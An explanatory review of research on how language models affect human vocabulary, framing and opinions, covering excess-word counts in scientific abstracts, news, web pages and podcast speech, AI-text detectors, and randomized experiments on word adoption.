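# Evidence that using language models changes people's vocabulary, framings and opinions

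## What would it mean for a language model to change how people speak and think?

Developers build a language model by training a program on large amounts of text until it can continue or answer text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026) reports that more than 1.2 billion people use it each week. Researchers are studying whether using language models changes people's vocabulary, opinions and ways of presenting an issue. Some also ask whether it could change the meaning of the words people use to argue about right and wrong.

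Developers usually train a language model in two stages. In the first, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a huge collection of mostly human writing. In the second, called preference tuning, human raters, or models used in their place, judge the model's answers, and the developers adjust the model towards the answers the raters prefer. The resulting model writes fluently, but not quite as people do.

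Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, measured how editing by language models changed the frequency of individual words. They asked several OpenAI models to polish, improve or rephrase scientific abstracts, emails, student essays and other human texts, then compared each word's odds of appearing before and after. If a word appeared in 1 of 100 originals and 10 of 100 edited versions, its odds rose elevenfold, from 1:99 to 10:90. The word's score is the logarithm of that ratio, so a score of zero means that editing didn't change how often the word appeared. "Delve" scored at or near the top for the early models, with "showcase" and "intricacies" close behind. Words like these are marker words, which language models use much more often than people did before ChatGPT. The list goes out of date, though.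 GPT-5, a later OpenAI model added in the paper's 2026 revision, uses "delve" far less.

Most of the research concerns writing assistants, tools built on a language model that suggest, edit or draft text for a person. People often use ChatGPT as one, usually to revise their own words. According to United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*, two-thirds of writing requests ask for changes to text that the user supplied.

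### One letter, five kinds of change

Suppose a mother is writing to her son's school about its rule that pupils are sent home for talking back to teachers. Her son has missed three days under this rule, and she thinks it is unfair. She types an angry draft and asks a writing assistant to improve it.

At a minimum, a language model can change a person's text without changing how they speak or think. Suppose a woman uses a model to revise a letter about discipline at a school. Her draft says "you should look at this again", and the letter she sends asks for "a meticulous review of the school's approach to discipline". A week later, she still has never said "meticulous" aloud. Yakura and colleagues, discussing the rise of marker words in scientific writing, point out that people can paste a word into a document without it entering their own vocabulary.

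Or she may start using the word herself. At a parents' meeting, with no notes or phone, she says that the school should be "meticulous" about recording whom it sends home. This is lexical adoption, and the usual explanation is entrenchment, in which each encounter with a word makes it a little easier to retrieve. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025), a study of unscripted spoken English, describes how repetition alone might make a word part of a speaker's language, even if it was never the speaker's own preference.

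Framing can change without any marker words appearing. Framing is the choice of which aspects of an issue to present, which reasons to give and what tone to use. The mother's draft was a complaint about an injustice to one boy. The edited letter is about lost learning time and the wellbeing of all pupils, and it expresses hope for a constructive conversation. It makes the same demand, but it argues for it differently and makes the writer seem like a different sort of person.

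A language model can change how a writer's opinion comes across without changing the opinion itself. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), 1,501 British adults rated their agreement with political propositions, listed their reasons and wrote a paragraph for each. A language model then wrote its own paragraph from one of these answers, which the writers could edit until it reflected their view. They edited it only 23% of the time. Readers who did not know which paragraphs came from a model judged the writers 4.5 points more extreme on a 100-point scale from the AI-assisted version, and also more optimistic and less angry. Because the writers stated their opinions before the model wrote anything, a difference between the two paragraphs is not evidence that their opinions changed.

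The writers preferred the AI paragraph to their own in 63% of cases, and in about half of those they said it reflected their opinion better. This could be because the model put into words what they had meant all along, or because reading a fluent paragraph nudged them towards what it said.

If the second story is right, the writer's opinion has moved. Suppose the mother would have rated her agreement with the statement "schools should never send a pupil home for rudeness" at 40 out of 100 before working on the letter, and rates it at 55 afterwards. This would be an attitude shift if the assistant caused it. The two ratings alone can't show that, since she might have talked to a friend or read a newspaper in between. A writer's own account can't settle it either. In *Reactive Writers* (2026), a study of people writing with an AI system, one participant remarked, "I can see that I have deviated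 from my original neutral stance", and was fine with it, having kept the right to refuse suggestions. The remark shows that the text was no longer neutral and that the writer accepted this, but not whether the writer now believed what the text said.

Finally, the meaning of a moral word may change in the community. Parents and teachers at this school might always have used "harm" for injuries and lasting distress, and over some years come to use it for a telling-off in front of the class as well. "The rule harms pupils" would then be true in many more cases, and it would still express the same condemnation. No single letter could bring this about, because the mother does not decide what "harm" means. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, compare a vocabulary to a codebook that a community maintains together. In their comparison, a word is only an index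 into the codebook, and communication works because speakers have roughly the same one.

However, people share the meanings of words only roughly. Their review cites research that found between 5 and 13 measurably different meanings of common nouns such as "penguin" among 100 people, who each assumed that the others shared their own. People presumably differ at least as much over "harm", so finding one daily ChatGPT user with an unusually broad idea of harm, such as a parent, would prove very little. A study would have to show that usage had changed across the community, and philosophers disagree about when a change in usage amounts to a change in meaning.

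Any of these five changes can happen without the others, so seeing one in a person doesn't show that the rest will follow. The mother could pick up "meticulous" and keep all her opinions. She could turn against the rule because the assistant told her something new about missed school days, while still applying "unfair" to exactly the same cases as before. She could also start calling a telling-off "harm" and still think the rule is good on balance. Han (2026) argues in *When the Feature Pool Goes Algorithmic* that people's language can grow more alike without their thought doing so, and that claims about thought therefore need separate measurements of judgment, memory, reasoning or the way people organise concepts.

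There are still good reasons to expect some spillover. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), a study of people's value priorities after conversations with language models, points to two older findings in psychology. People who tailor a message to an audience later remember and evaluate its subject in line with what they wrote, and people infer their own attitudes partly from their own behaviour. For example, a mother who has signed a letter about wellbeing may come to think that wellbeing was what bothered her. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* raises the larger worry that repeated exposure could spread political and social beliefs as it spreads words. These are good reasons to measure opinions as well as words, but they don't show that opinions have changed, and a rise in the use of "delve" can't show which of them is correct.

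### Three routes of influence

The mother encountered the model's language by using the model. The head teacher encounters it in the mother's letter and in others that parents drafted the same way. A father who has never used ChatGPT hears the mother speak at the meeting, likes how she puts things, and copies her. People can pick up a model's words, and perhaps its framings and opinions, by using it, reading text drafted with it, or imitating someone who uses it.

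Some evidence for the reading route already goes beyond vocabulary. Röttger and colleagues recruited a further 8,798 readers and found that they trusted AI-assisted writers more, and found AI writing more persuasive, when the model had distorted the writer's self-presentation more strongly. The evidence for imitation is weaker. Yakura and colleagues simulated a network of speakers in which one well-connected source never stops using its favoured word. The word spread to speakers with no direct link to the source, and it spread much further than when an ordinary speaker was the one who never stopped using it. The simulation shows what could happen in a network of this shape, but it doesn't measure how much of anyone's actual vocabulary arrived this way.

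Language models can also make people use a word less. Han points out that once people recognise a word as typical of AI, they may begin to avoid it. Someone who drops "delve" for fear of sounding like a chatbot has changed their vocabulary because of language models, but a study that looked only for increases in word use would miss this.

The indirect routes complicate the most obvious kind of study, a comparison of people who use ChatGPT with people who don't. The father in the example counts as a non-user even though he picked up the words secondhand, so the comparison would understate the influence. It could also overstate it, since people who chose to use ChatGPT may have written and thought differently to begin with.

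### The two main study designs

Researchers can look for a change in how people speak or think by comparing texts or recordings from before and after ChatGPT appeared. But language changes anyway, so the effect of ChatGPT is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without ChatGPT (the counterfactual).

Whether a word is more common than expected depends on its earlier trend. Suppose, as an invented example, that "meticulous" appeared in 10 of every 10,000 school newsletters in 2020, 11 in 2021, 12 in 2022 and 26 in 2023. Continuing the earlier trend would give 13 for 2023, so the word is twice as common as expected, an excess of 13 per 10,000. If the earlier figures had instead been 10, 15 and 22, the word would already have been growing by about half each year. That trend would give roughly 33 for 2023, so the same 26 would be a shortfall.

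Researchers have to estimate the counterfactual because nobody can observe it. Some extend a word's earlier trend, as in this example. Others build a comparison series, called a synthetic control, from words that language models do not use unusually often. With either method, something other than ChatGPT may have caused the change. In the podcasts that Yakura and colleagues collected, "pandemic" and "vaccine" surged in 2020 and 2021 for reasons unrelated to language models. "Prompt" rose after 2022 because people had begun to talk about prompting language models, which is not evidence that they were imitating them. Changes in transcription software can also affect the word counts. The researchers noticed an odd increase in "um" in YouTube's own transcripts from about May 2020. They suspected that YouTube had switched to software that kept hesitations in, so they transcribed all the audio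 themselves with one fixed model.

Han notes that written data alone cannot show whether a writer has absorbed a word or an assistant put it there. This further ambiguity would remain even if we knew exactly what people would have written without language models. Comparing texts over time is a good way to detect change across millions of texts and in ordinary life, but it gives much weaker evidence of how the writers themselves changed.

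The other main design is the randomized experiment. Researchers assign people to treatments at random, so the groups differ beforehand only by chance, and they can use the comparison group to estimate the counterfactual. Yakura and colleagues had 496 people play a picture-guessing game with a chatbot. The researchers instructed the chatbot to use only one of two synonyms, such as "mug" or "cup", and chose the word at random for each player. After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, the players described new pictures aloud with no chatbot present. They used a given word 58% of the time if the chatbot had used it, and 23% if the chatbot had used its synonym.

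The effect size is how much the outcome changes with the treatment. Here it is 58 minus 23, or 35 percentage points (the paper gives 36, presumably because of rounding). The effect depends on the comparison group. The players in the 23% group had heard the rival word, which probably drew some of them away from this one. If they had heard neither word, the effect would likely have been smaller.

To gauge the size of a difference in opinions or impressions, researchers often divide it by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the answers spread. Readers in the study by Röttger and colleagues judged AI-assisted writers 7.8 points more confident on a 100-point scale. Ratings of the unassisted paragraphs had a standard deviation of 24.1, so the difference was roughly a third of a standard deviation, which is noticeable but not dramatic. The same readers judged the writers 0.8 points less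 open to changing their views. With some 10,000 readers, even a difference this small is statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would seldom produce it, but less than one point in a hundred hardly matters.

What an experiment can explain also depends on which groups it compares. *Contaminated Collaboration* (2026), a study of gender bias in student writing, compares a control group, a group with a neutral assistant and a group with a gender-biased one. Without the neutral group, the researchers could not have separated the effect of the assistant's gender bias from the effect of having any assistant. They also brought the students into a laboratory so that nobody could consult another chatbot.

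Experiments are limited in time and scale. The picture game was a single session with native English speakers recruited online, and the researchers tested their memory for the words after a few minutes. An experiment like this can show that a chatbot can change a person's word choice, and a similar one that ends with an opinion question can show the same for attitudes. Changes in a shared moral meaning are harder to test because the meaning belongs to a group. Researchers would have to assign whole communities to different language models, or to none, and track for years how their members use a word like "harm".

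## How much has written vocabulary changed since ChatGPT?

Researchers have measured changes in written vocabulary most closely in scientific papers, especially in their abstracts. PubMed, an index of biomedical research, adds more than a million abstracts a year, all in much the same format. In *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025) searched 15.1 million English-language abstracts from 2010 to 2024 for words that had become more common than their earlier trends predicted. They borrowed the idea from studies of excess mortality, which compared deaths during the Covid pandemic with the number expected from earlier years.

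### Counting excess words

For each word and year, Kobak and colleagues computed the share of abstracts that contained the word at least once. They then projected what that share would have been in 2024 without language models. The projection starts from the 2022 share and adds twice the rise between 2021 and 2022, once for each of the two years that follow:

expected share in 2024 = share in 2022 + 2 × (share in 2022 − share in 2021)

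They left out 2023 because language models might already have affected it. If a word was becoming rarer between 2021 and 2022, they kept its expected share at the 2022 level instead of letting it fall further. This makes them more likely to miss an excess than to find a false one.

If a word appeared in 4.0% of abstracts in 2021 and 4.4% in 2022, its expected share for 2024 is 4.4 + 2 × 0.4, or 5.2%. If the observed share is 9.2%, the gap is 4.0 percentage points and the ratio is 9.2 divided by 5.2, or about 1.8. The ratio is useful for finding rare words that have surged, such as "delves", which had a ratio of 28 in 2024 but was still rare. The gap is useful for finding common words that have risen, such as "potential", whose gap of 5.2 points means that tens of thousands more abstracts contained it than expected.

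If nothing else raised the invented word above its trend, the gap also means that at least 4% of abstracts went through a language model. The true share could be far higher, because some edited abstracts won't contain the word and some that do would have contained it anyway. For example, if models had edited 20% of all abstracts, the word might appear in 25.2% of the edited ones and 5.2% of the others. The edited abstracts would then contribute 5.04 percentage points to the overall share and the others 4.16, which adds up to the same 9.2% and leaves the same gap of 4 points.

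To raise the minimum, the researchers counted abstracts that contained at least one word from a list. An abstract with "showcasing" but no "delves" now counts, and an abstract with both counts only once. Adding words to the list helps only up to a point. If nearly every abstract in 2022 already contained a listed word, the expected share is close to 100%, which leaves little room for a gap between it and the actual share. The best list of rarer words had 291 entries, each in fewer than 2% of abstracts, and gave a gap of 13.6 percentage points. A separate list of ten common words, including "crucial", "insights" and "notably", gave 13.4. Averaging the two gives the headline estimate that language models processed at least 13.5% of PubMed abstracts in 2024, which is at least 200,000 papers out of about 1.5 million a year.

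The researchers chose both lists to make the gap as large as possible. In a small sample, that could let chance inflate the gap, but with over a million abstracts a year, chance can't have added much. The projection is a bigger risk because it relies on only two years of data to account for everything else that might have changed.

### Was 2024 unusual?

Scientific vocabulary changes all the time, so Kobak and colleagues ran the same analysis for every year from 2013. "Ebola" reached about 10 times its expected share in 2015 and "Zika" about 40 times in 2017, but no word exceeded its expected share by more than one percentage point between 2013 and 2019. The number of words well above their trend reached 190 in 2021, during the Covid pandemic, and 454 in 2024.

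They also compared the two shocks by the number of papers affected. Four words ("covid", "pandemic", "coronavirus" and "sars") gave a combined gap of 6.9 points in 2021, about half the figure for language models in 2024. This probably understates the difference, because papers about Covid can hardly avoid naming it, so the four words should catch most of them, while many abstracts edited with language models will contain no marker words.

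The best evidence that language models were responsible is the type of word that became more common. The researchers sorted all 900 excess words from 2013 to 2024 into content words, such as "masks", and style words, such as "intricate", without looking at which year each word came from. The Covid words were almost all content words, which are mostly nouns. Of the 454 excess words in 2024, 379 were style words, and two-thirds of those were verbs. A new disease or laboratory technique can easily explain a surge in nouns, but it is hard to think of a discovery that would make heart surgeons and microbiologists start using verbs such as "showcasing" in the same year.

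The minimum varied widely between groups of papers. It was about 5% for papers from the United Kingdom and Australia and about 20% for papers from China, South Korea and Taiwan. It was 7% for *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell* together, 34% for South Korean papers in the journal *Sensors*, and 41% for computation papers from China.

Kobak and colleagues point out that native English speakers might use language models just as often as others but be better at noticing and removing the odd words, which could explain these differences. They suspect that the true share for the whole field is closer to the highest figures, near 40%, which come from the groups whose use is easiest to detect.

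### From a minimum to an estimate

To get an estimate rather than a minimum, researchers need to know how often the marker words appear in text that a model has edited. They can find out by producing such text, as Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did in *Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers*. The study covered 1.12 million preprints and journal papers from January 2020 to September 2024, and used a method the team had first applied to peer reviews.

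The researchers started with paragraphs that scientists had written before ChatGPT. A language model summarised each paragraph as an outline, then wrote a new paragraph from the outline. The human and model versions had nearly the same content, and the researchers measured how often each word appeared in the sentences of each. They then treated newer papers as a mixture of the two kinds of sentence and estimated the proportion that came from a model. For example, if a word appears in 1% of human sentences, 5% of model sentences and 2% of the sentences in new papers, then a quarter of the new sentences came from a model, because three-quarters of 1 plus a quarter of 5 is 2. With the full vocabulary, the researchers choose the proportion that makes the observed sentences most probable.

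| Field | Abstracts, September 2024 | Introductions, September 2024 | Reading in November 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 22.5% | 19.6% | 2.4% |
| Electrical engineering and systems science | 18.0% | 18.4% | 2.9% |
| Nature journals | 8.9% | 9.4% | 3.4% |
| Mathematics | 7.7% | 4.1% | 2.5% |

OpenAI released ChatGPT on the last day of November 2022, so the estimates in the right-hand column should be close to zero and are mostly false positives. These false positives matter little for computer science, but they could account for about a third of the figure for mathematics abstracts. When Liang and colleagues tested the method on mixtures they had made themselves, with between 0% and 25% model text, the estimates were within 3.5 percentage points of the truth.

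These percentages describe sentences that a model substantially rewrote. When the researchers had a model proofread a set of abstracts, the estimate rose by only about one percentage point, which suggests that the method barely detects scientists who use ChatGPT just to fix their grammar.

The result also depends on which model the researchers use and how they prompt it, since the scientists they study may be using other models in other ways. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, compare two mixture studies of computer science abstracts from early 2024. An earlier version of Liang and colleagues' work put the LLM-assisted share at 18%, and Geng and Trotta put it at 35%.

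Holzwarth and colleagues avoid generating any text. Let *h* be the share of human-written texts that contain a word, *m* the share of model-edited texts that contain it, and β the share of texts that a model edited. The observed share is then

observed = (1 − β) × *h* + β × *m*

which rearranges to

β = (observed − *h*) / (*m* − *h*)

They estimate *h* by extending the trend from 2018 to 2022. *m* is unknown but can't exceed 100%, so setting it to 100% gives the smallest possible β. In December 2025, for example, 50% of abstracts contained the word "these", against an expected 33%. Dividing this 17-point gap by the 67 points between 33% and 100% raises the minimum β to 25%.

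The next step is to use a word list so broad that nearly every edited text contains at least one of the words. Then *m* is close to 100%, and the minimum should be close to the true value. Kobak and colleagues had to avoid lists this broad because the gap shrinks as the expected share approaches 100%. Dividing the gap by 100% minus the expected share corrects for this.

Holzwarth and colleagues applied this analysis to 1.19 million papers in PubMed Central, a free full-text archive. A model has more chances to leave a trace in a long text, so they also ran the analysis on random 255-word passages, about the length of an abstract.

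| Text examined | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract | 9% | 31% | 53% | 68% |
| Whole paper | 19% | 52% | 77% | 89% |
| Passage from the Discussion | 10% | 35% | 57% | 68% |
| Passage from the Methods | 3% | 14% | 28% | 32% |
| Passage from anywhere in the main text | 7% | 21% | 36% | 40% |

The 89% includes every paper with traces of a model anywhere in it, so one polished section may be enough for a paper to count. Only 40% of random passages from the same papers show signs of a model.

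These numbers are much higher than most earlier ones. *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* (Gray, 2025) estimates the share at around 10%, perhaps slightly more, across all fields for papers published in 2024. Much of the difference comes from the method, because Gray's estimate is based on how much the use of marker words rose and so misses LLM-edited papers that lack them. Holzwarth and colleagues also cite a study by Kyle Siler that put the share of full papers at 57% for 2025, and argue that this is too low as well.

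Still, their estimate depends heavily on the projection. To compare countries, they used a fixed list of words, at least one of which appeared in 83% of papers in 2022 and 95% in 2025. If the share among unaided papers had stayed at 83%, the formula would give 12 divided by 17, or 71%. Allowing for the earlier upward trend lowers this to 68%. But if people had started using these words more often on their own, so that 90% of unaided papers would have contained one by 2025, the same data would give 5 divided by 10, or 50%. The researchers checked their method in a simulation and recovered the true share to within two percentage points, but the simulation treated the human frequencies as known, so it didn't test the projection.

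A better reason to believe the high figures is that they roughly match scientists' own reports of using language models. Holzwarth and colleagues cite a mid-2025 survey by the publisher Wiley in which over 70% of respondents said they used language models for writing assistance. Disclosures in papers are a poor guide to actual use. Liang and colleagues read 200 computer science papers from February 2024 and found only two that disclosed using a model in the writing.

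### News in 34 languages

Scientists might be a special case, because many write in a second language and abstracts are formulaic enough to hand over to a language model. Juzek (2026), in *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, looked for the same change in news writing.

To build a list of marker words for each language, he first took up to 100,000 sentences per language from the news of 2020 and 2021, cut each one in half, and had GPT-4.1-mini, an OpenAI model, continue from the first half. He then compared the model's second half with the journalist's original. In English, forms of "emphasize" appeared in 5,180 of the model's continuations and 16 of the journalists'. Verbs meaning "emphasize" or "highlight" were among the words the model overused in 24 of the 34 languages, and adjectives meaning "innovative" were in 18.

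Juzek then counted each language's top 20 marker words in real news. Their use rose in 26 languages and fell in eight between 2020–2021 and 2023–2024, with an average change of +15.1%. It rose by 25.5% in English and 70.8% in German but fell by a third in Persian. Comparison words, which the model and the journalists had used about equally often, fell by 4.5% on average.

An average rise of 15% is small compared with the rise in scientific writing. Juzek suggests that journalists need less help because they usually write in a language they already know well. Using the top 50 words in each language instead of the top 20 lowers the average rise to 9.9%.

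A change of this size could have other causes. The news collection consists of shuffled sentences with no record of which site each came from, and the mix of sites changes from year to year. If the collection gained more business news, "innovative" might rise without any journalist changing their style. The comparison words help rule this out only if a new mix of sites would affect them as much as the marker words. Many of the marker words were also rising slowly before ChatGPT. All 34 changes, including the eight falls, are statistically significant, but with billions of words almost any change would be.

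GPT-4.1-mini came out after the period in question, but it probably didn't pick up its tendency to use these words from the news of 2023 and 2024. Juzek compared its English list with those of older models, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was in use during that period, ranked the words in nearly the same order.

### The web, and the trouble with detectors

The most recent figures for the whole web come from Pew Research Center, an American research organisation. In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) sampled 490,000 English-language pages from a public web archive, covering January 2021 to July 2026. They scored each page with Open Pangram, a program that uses patterns of wording to rate text from 0 (fully human) to 1 (fully AI-generated). They counted a page as showing signs of AI if it scored 0.2 or more.

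In July 2026, 10% of pages did. The sample includes many old pages that no language model could have written. Among pages with a publication date after ChatGPT's release, the figure was 35%. However, only 10% to 15% of pages in the archive have a date, so the 35% is based on at most about 1,500 pages from that month. News articles and blog posts are probably overrepresented among them.

Bestvater and colleagues also counted 27 words and phrases typical of AI, including "delve" and "tapestry" but also everyday words like "key" and "significant". On dated pages from after ChatGPT's release, these rose from 12 per 10,000 words in the first half of 2023 to 28 in the second half of 2025. More than half of the rise had happened by the second half of 2023. The figure for the first half of 2023 comes from pages that were only a few months old, so there can't have been many of them, and the exact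 size of the increase deserves little weight.

Open Pangram also makes mistakes. It flagged about 1% of pages from 2021 and 2022, which Pew Research Center, in its methodology for the study, attributes to misclassified human writing. If the program still flags 1% of human pages, then about 90 of the 1,000 pages it flagged in July 2026 were human. An error of this size hardly affects the overall trend, but it matters where the figures are low. For example, about 1% of pages on .edu sites showed signs of AI in early 2026, compared with 0.3% to 0.6% before ChatGPT, and such a small difference is hard to interpret.

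As a check, the researchers ran 62,370 pages through a commercial detector from the same company. The two programs agreed on 96% of pages, but both leave most pages unflagged, so they would agree on most pages even if they flagged them at random. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.61, where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect agreement. If the two programs flagged about the same number of pages, these figures imply that more than a third of the pages flagged by one were not flagged by the other.

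The two programs gave similar overall percentages, but Pew Research Center had set the 0.2 threshold to align them, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. A separate study of the Internet Archive, which the methodology also cites, provides better support because it used different methods and also arrived at 35% for newly published websites.

Other detectors have done worse. Holzwarth and colleagues list two that examined the same 2023 abstracts in language-technology research and estimated that 7% and 4% were AI-assisted. They left out a third because it reported high AI use in papers from before 2022. Liang and colleagues cite their own earlier finding that detectors mistook language learners' writing for AI text. A detector with a steady error rate can still track a trend across half a million pages, but the same error rate could lead a teacher checking one essay to accuse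 a student falsely. The error rate seems to be higher for students writing in a second language.

These errors could also become more common. If people pick up the wording of language models, their unaided writing will look more like AI text, and a detector trained on older human writing may flag more of it as AI-generated.

### Why models overuse these words

A model trained only to continue human text should use "emphasize" about as often as the people who wrote that text. Models use it more often, and the main suspected cause is preference tuning, the second stage of training. Raters judge whole answers, but word choice can influence their judgement. If they even slightly favour answers that sound polished, the tuning makes polished words more likely everywhere, including where raters would not have missed them.

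Juzek and Zina Ward found that AI-generated text overuses many of the words surging in scientific writing. Drawing on earlier research, including his work with Ward, Juzek later suggested that tuning may reward a style that people recognise as helpful, safe or sophisticated.

Some of the results from the 34 languages fit this account. The same ideas recur in languages as different as Turkish and Chinese, as one would expect if a model learned its preferences mostly from feedback on English and carried them over to other languages. The preferences also vary by developer. GPT-4.1-mini's ranking of overused English words correlated at 0.85 with that of Anthropic's Claude Haiku, but only at 0.46 with that of Google's Gemini. Repeated runs of the same model correlated at 0.96. If human writing alone set the preferences, one might expect models to agree more closely, since developers presumably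 train them on much of the same public text.

This evidence is suggestive at best, because training texts could produce the same pattern across languages even if raters had no effect. Developers also choose different training texts, and Juzek notes that English dominates those too. The cleanest test is to compare one model before and after preference tuning, but the 34-language study looked only at finished chat models.

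### The fall of "delve"

"Delve" became famous as a sign of AI writing. Kousha and Thelwall (2026), in *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?*, tracked twelve such words across six databases of academic papers. Between 2022 and 2024, use of "delve" rose by 1,500%, "underscore" by 1,000% and "intricate" by 700%. Juzek's review of the research describes a later shift, in which the best-known of these words may decline once they attract public attention, while other words that models tend to use keep rising.

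There are at least three possible reasons for a fall in the use of "delve". Writers may still use a model but delete the words that reveal it. Liang and colleagues cite research in which peer reviewers had come to see "delve" as a sign that an author was not a native speaker, and writers tried to remove such words from their drafts. People may also avoid the word when they write without a model. Or the models may have changed. In the 2026 revision of their paper, Yakura and colleagues found that GPT-5 uses "delve" far less than earlier models. We can't distinguish these explanations by counting words, and only the second would be a change in anyone's own vocabulary.

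So a fall in "delve" doesn't mean that people are using language models less. In the larger web dataset, the rate of AI-typical words on newer pages fell from 28 to 26 per 10,000 between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, while the share of .com pages that the detector flagged rose from 6.6% to 9.4%. Researchers who rely on a fixed list of words from 2024 could mistake better-disguised AI text, or text from a newer model, for a decline in use.

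### Mostly the use of a tool

Kobak and colleagues acknowledge that word counts can't separate the effect of people writing with language models from the effect of people adopting the models' words themselves, but they guess that the second effect is much smaller and slower. Holzwarth and colleagues make the same assumption.

Their data give some reason to agree with them. In December 2025, passages from the Discussion showed signs of a model about twice as often as passages of the same length from the Methods. Each section is compared with its own earlier trend, so the difference isn't simply due to Discussions having always used words like "crucial" more often. If scientists had absorbed the new vocabulary, one would expect them to use it across sections, at least to some extent. The difference makes more sense if they asked a model for help with the argument and wrote up the laboratory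 procedure themselves.

The differences between countries also suggest that the new vocabulary comes from a tool. In 2025 the estimate was 37% for countries where most people are native English speakers and 72% for other countries. Before ChatGPT, authors in those other countries used the marker words less than native speakers did, but by 2025 they had almost caught up. It's hard to believe that so many people improved their own English vocabulary that much in three years, so they probably had language models edit their writing.

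These arguments make tool use the best explanation for most of the rise. How much of the remainder comes from people who have adopted the words themselves is still unclear. This also affects estimates of tool use, which attribute every "crucial" above the old trend to a model, even if a person wrote it unaided. To measure how much people have adopted the words, researchers need language produced without an assistant, so some have turned to recordings of speech.

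## Are people speaking differently, or only using a tool to write?

Unscripted speech is a much better test than a paper or an email of whether someone has adopted a word, because nobody can paste text into a live conversation. If a scientist says "meticulous" while answering a question she didn't expect, the word came from her own vocabulary. Her answer still doesn't show whether she picked it up from a chatbot, a colleague or a novel.

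Many recordings are of scripted speech. A scientist might ask ChatGPT to draft a conference talk and then read it aloud. If she says "delve", she may only be reading out a word the model chose, in which case the recording is no better evidence of her own vocabulary than an edited abstract would be.

### Talks and speeches

Yakura and colleagues faced this problem in the first version of their study, from 2024. They transcribed about 280,000 English-language talks and lectures from the YouTube channels of academic institutions. For each word, they fitted a straight line to the logarithm of its monthly frequency, starting three years before ChatGPT's release, and let the slope change on the day of the release. They used the change in slope as their estimate of ChatGPT's effect. After 18 months, "delve" was 48% more common than expected from its earlier trend, "meticulous" 40% and "realm" 35%.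 Growth in the use of "underscore" and "groundbreaking", which ChatGPT also uses unusually often, did not speed up significantly.

When the researchers looked at videos in which someone said "delve", they found some speakers talking freely and others reading from a manuscript. The 48% therefore reflects both people picking up the word and people reading text written with a language model, in unknown proportions.

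Geng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia*, compared writing and speech at machine learning conferences by counting eight words that ChatGPT favours, including "significant", "crucial" and "comprehensive", in more than 30,000 abstracts and 1,000 talks. At one conference, the words became more common both in the abstracts of papers chosen for a talk and in the talks, but the rise in the talks was smaller. This pattern would be expected if people mostly used a tool to write and adopted a few of its words, but also if they adopted none and some of them read out phrases from their papers. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that speakers may have prepared their talks or slides with a language model.

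Parliamentary speeches are even harder to interpret. In the House of Commons, the Conservative MP Tom Tugendhat accused Labour members of reading out text from ChatGPT, citing the phrase "I rise to speak" as evidence (The Independent, *Labour MPs accused of using ChatGPT to write speeches*). According to DESIblitz (2025), Pimlico Journal counted 635 uses of the phrase in the official record for 2025 so far, against 231 in the period it used for comparison. But MPs have used the phrase for almost 200 years (Windows Central, *British politicians are apparently using ChatGPT to write their speeches*), and the July 2024 general election brought in more than 300 new members, who may rely more on a stock opening.

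Even if ChatGPT did cause the increase, the most likely explanation is that politicians are reading out speeches drafted with it. The Labour MP Mike Reader told PoliticsHome that many MPs draft speeches with tools like ChatGPT every day. There are also signs of AI use in politicians' written work. Edinburgh Napier University (2026) reports that 15% of the UK parliamentary motions in a study contained some AI-assisted text in 2026, up from 3.5% in 2022. In the United States, *The em-dash em-beds in Congress* (2026) tracked the long dash, another supposed sign of AI writing, in 146,239 press releases from congressional offices. Its use was flat until 2024 and rose in 2025. Because dashes aren't spoken, this is only a change in how offices prepare text, but the same offices presumably prepare speeches.

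### Finding unscripted conversations

For the July 2026 version of their study, Yakura and colleagues started with 1.4 million English-language podcast episodes published between January 2017 and April 2026. They used software that tells voices apart to examine ten minutes from the middle of each episode, and kept only episodes with at least two speakers and four exchanges. This removed monologues, but two hosts can still read from a script.

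To catch those cases, the researchers trained a program to recognise spontaneous speech. Three research assistants, who did not know what the study was about, listened to clips from 399 episodes and rated each episode from 1 (clearly scripted) to 4 (clearly spontaneous). They listened for hesitations, repetitions, self-corrections and fillers such as "um", which people produce when they work out a sentence as they say it. Five of these in 30 seconds were enough for speech to count as spontaneous. The program learned to predict the ratings from the sound alone and was right about 90% of the time on episodes it had not been trained on. The researchers kept episodes with a predicted rating above 3, which left 824,634 episodes and 737,083 hours of speech.

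This careful filter can still miss scripted speech, because both checks used only the middle of an episode. The average episode lasts 54 minutes, and the researchers counted a word if it appeared anywhere in it. Suppose a host reads out an introduction written by ChatGPT ("today we delve into the science of sleep") and then chats freely with a guest for an hour. The episode would pass both checks, and "delve" would count as unscripted. Repeating the count on only the middle of each episode would show how much this matters.

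### What would have happened to "delve" without ChatGPT?

In the 2024 version, the researchers assumed that each word's earlier trend would continue in a straight line. For the 2026 version, they built a synthetic control for each word from other words, called donors, that had followed a similar path before ChatGPT.

Here is an invented example with two donors:

| Share of episodes containing the word | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
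|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donor A | 1.0% | 1.4% | 1.8% | 2.2% |
| Donor B | 3.0% | 3.0% | 3.0% | 2.8% |
| Half A, half B | 2.0% | 2.2% | 2.4% | 2.5% |
| "Delve" | 2.0% | 2.2% | 2.4% | 3.6% |

Neither donor alone resembles "delve", but an equal mix of the two matches it exactly until 2022. The mix reaches 2.5% in 2023, which is the estimate for "delve" without ChatGPT. The observed 3.6% is 44% higher. Extending the earlier trend in a straight line would have given 2.6%. The mix gives slightly less because Donor B dipped in 2023, and whatever caused the dip might have affected "delve" too.

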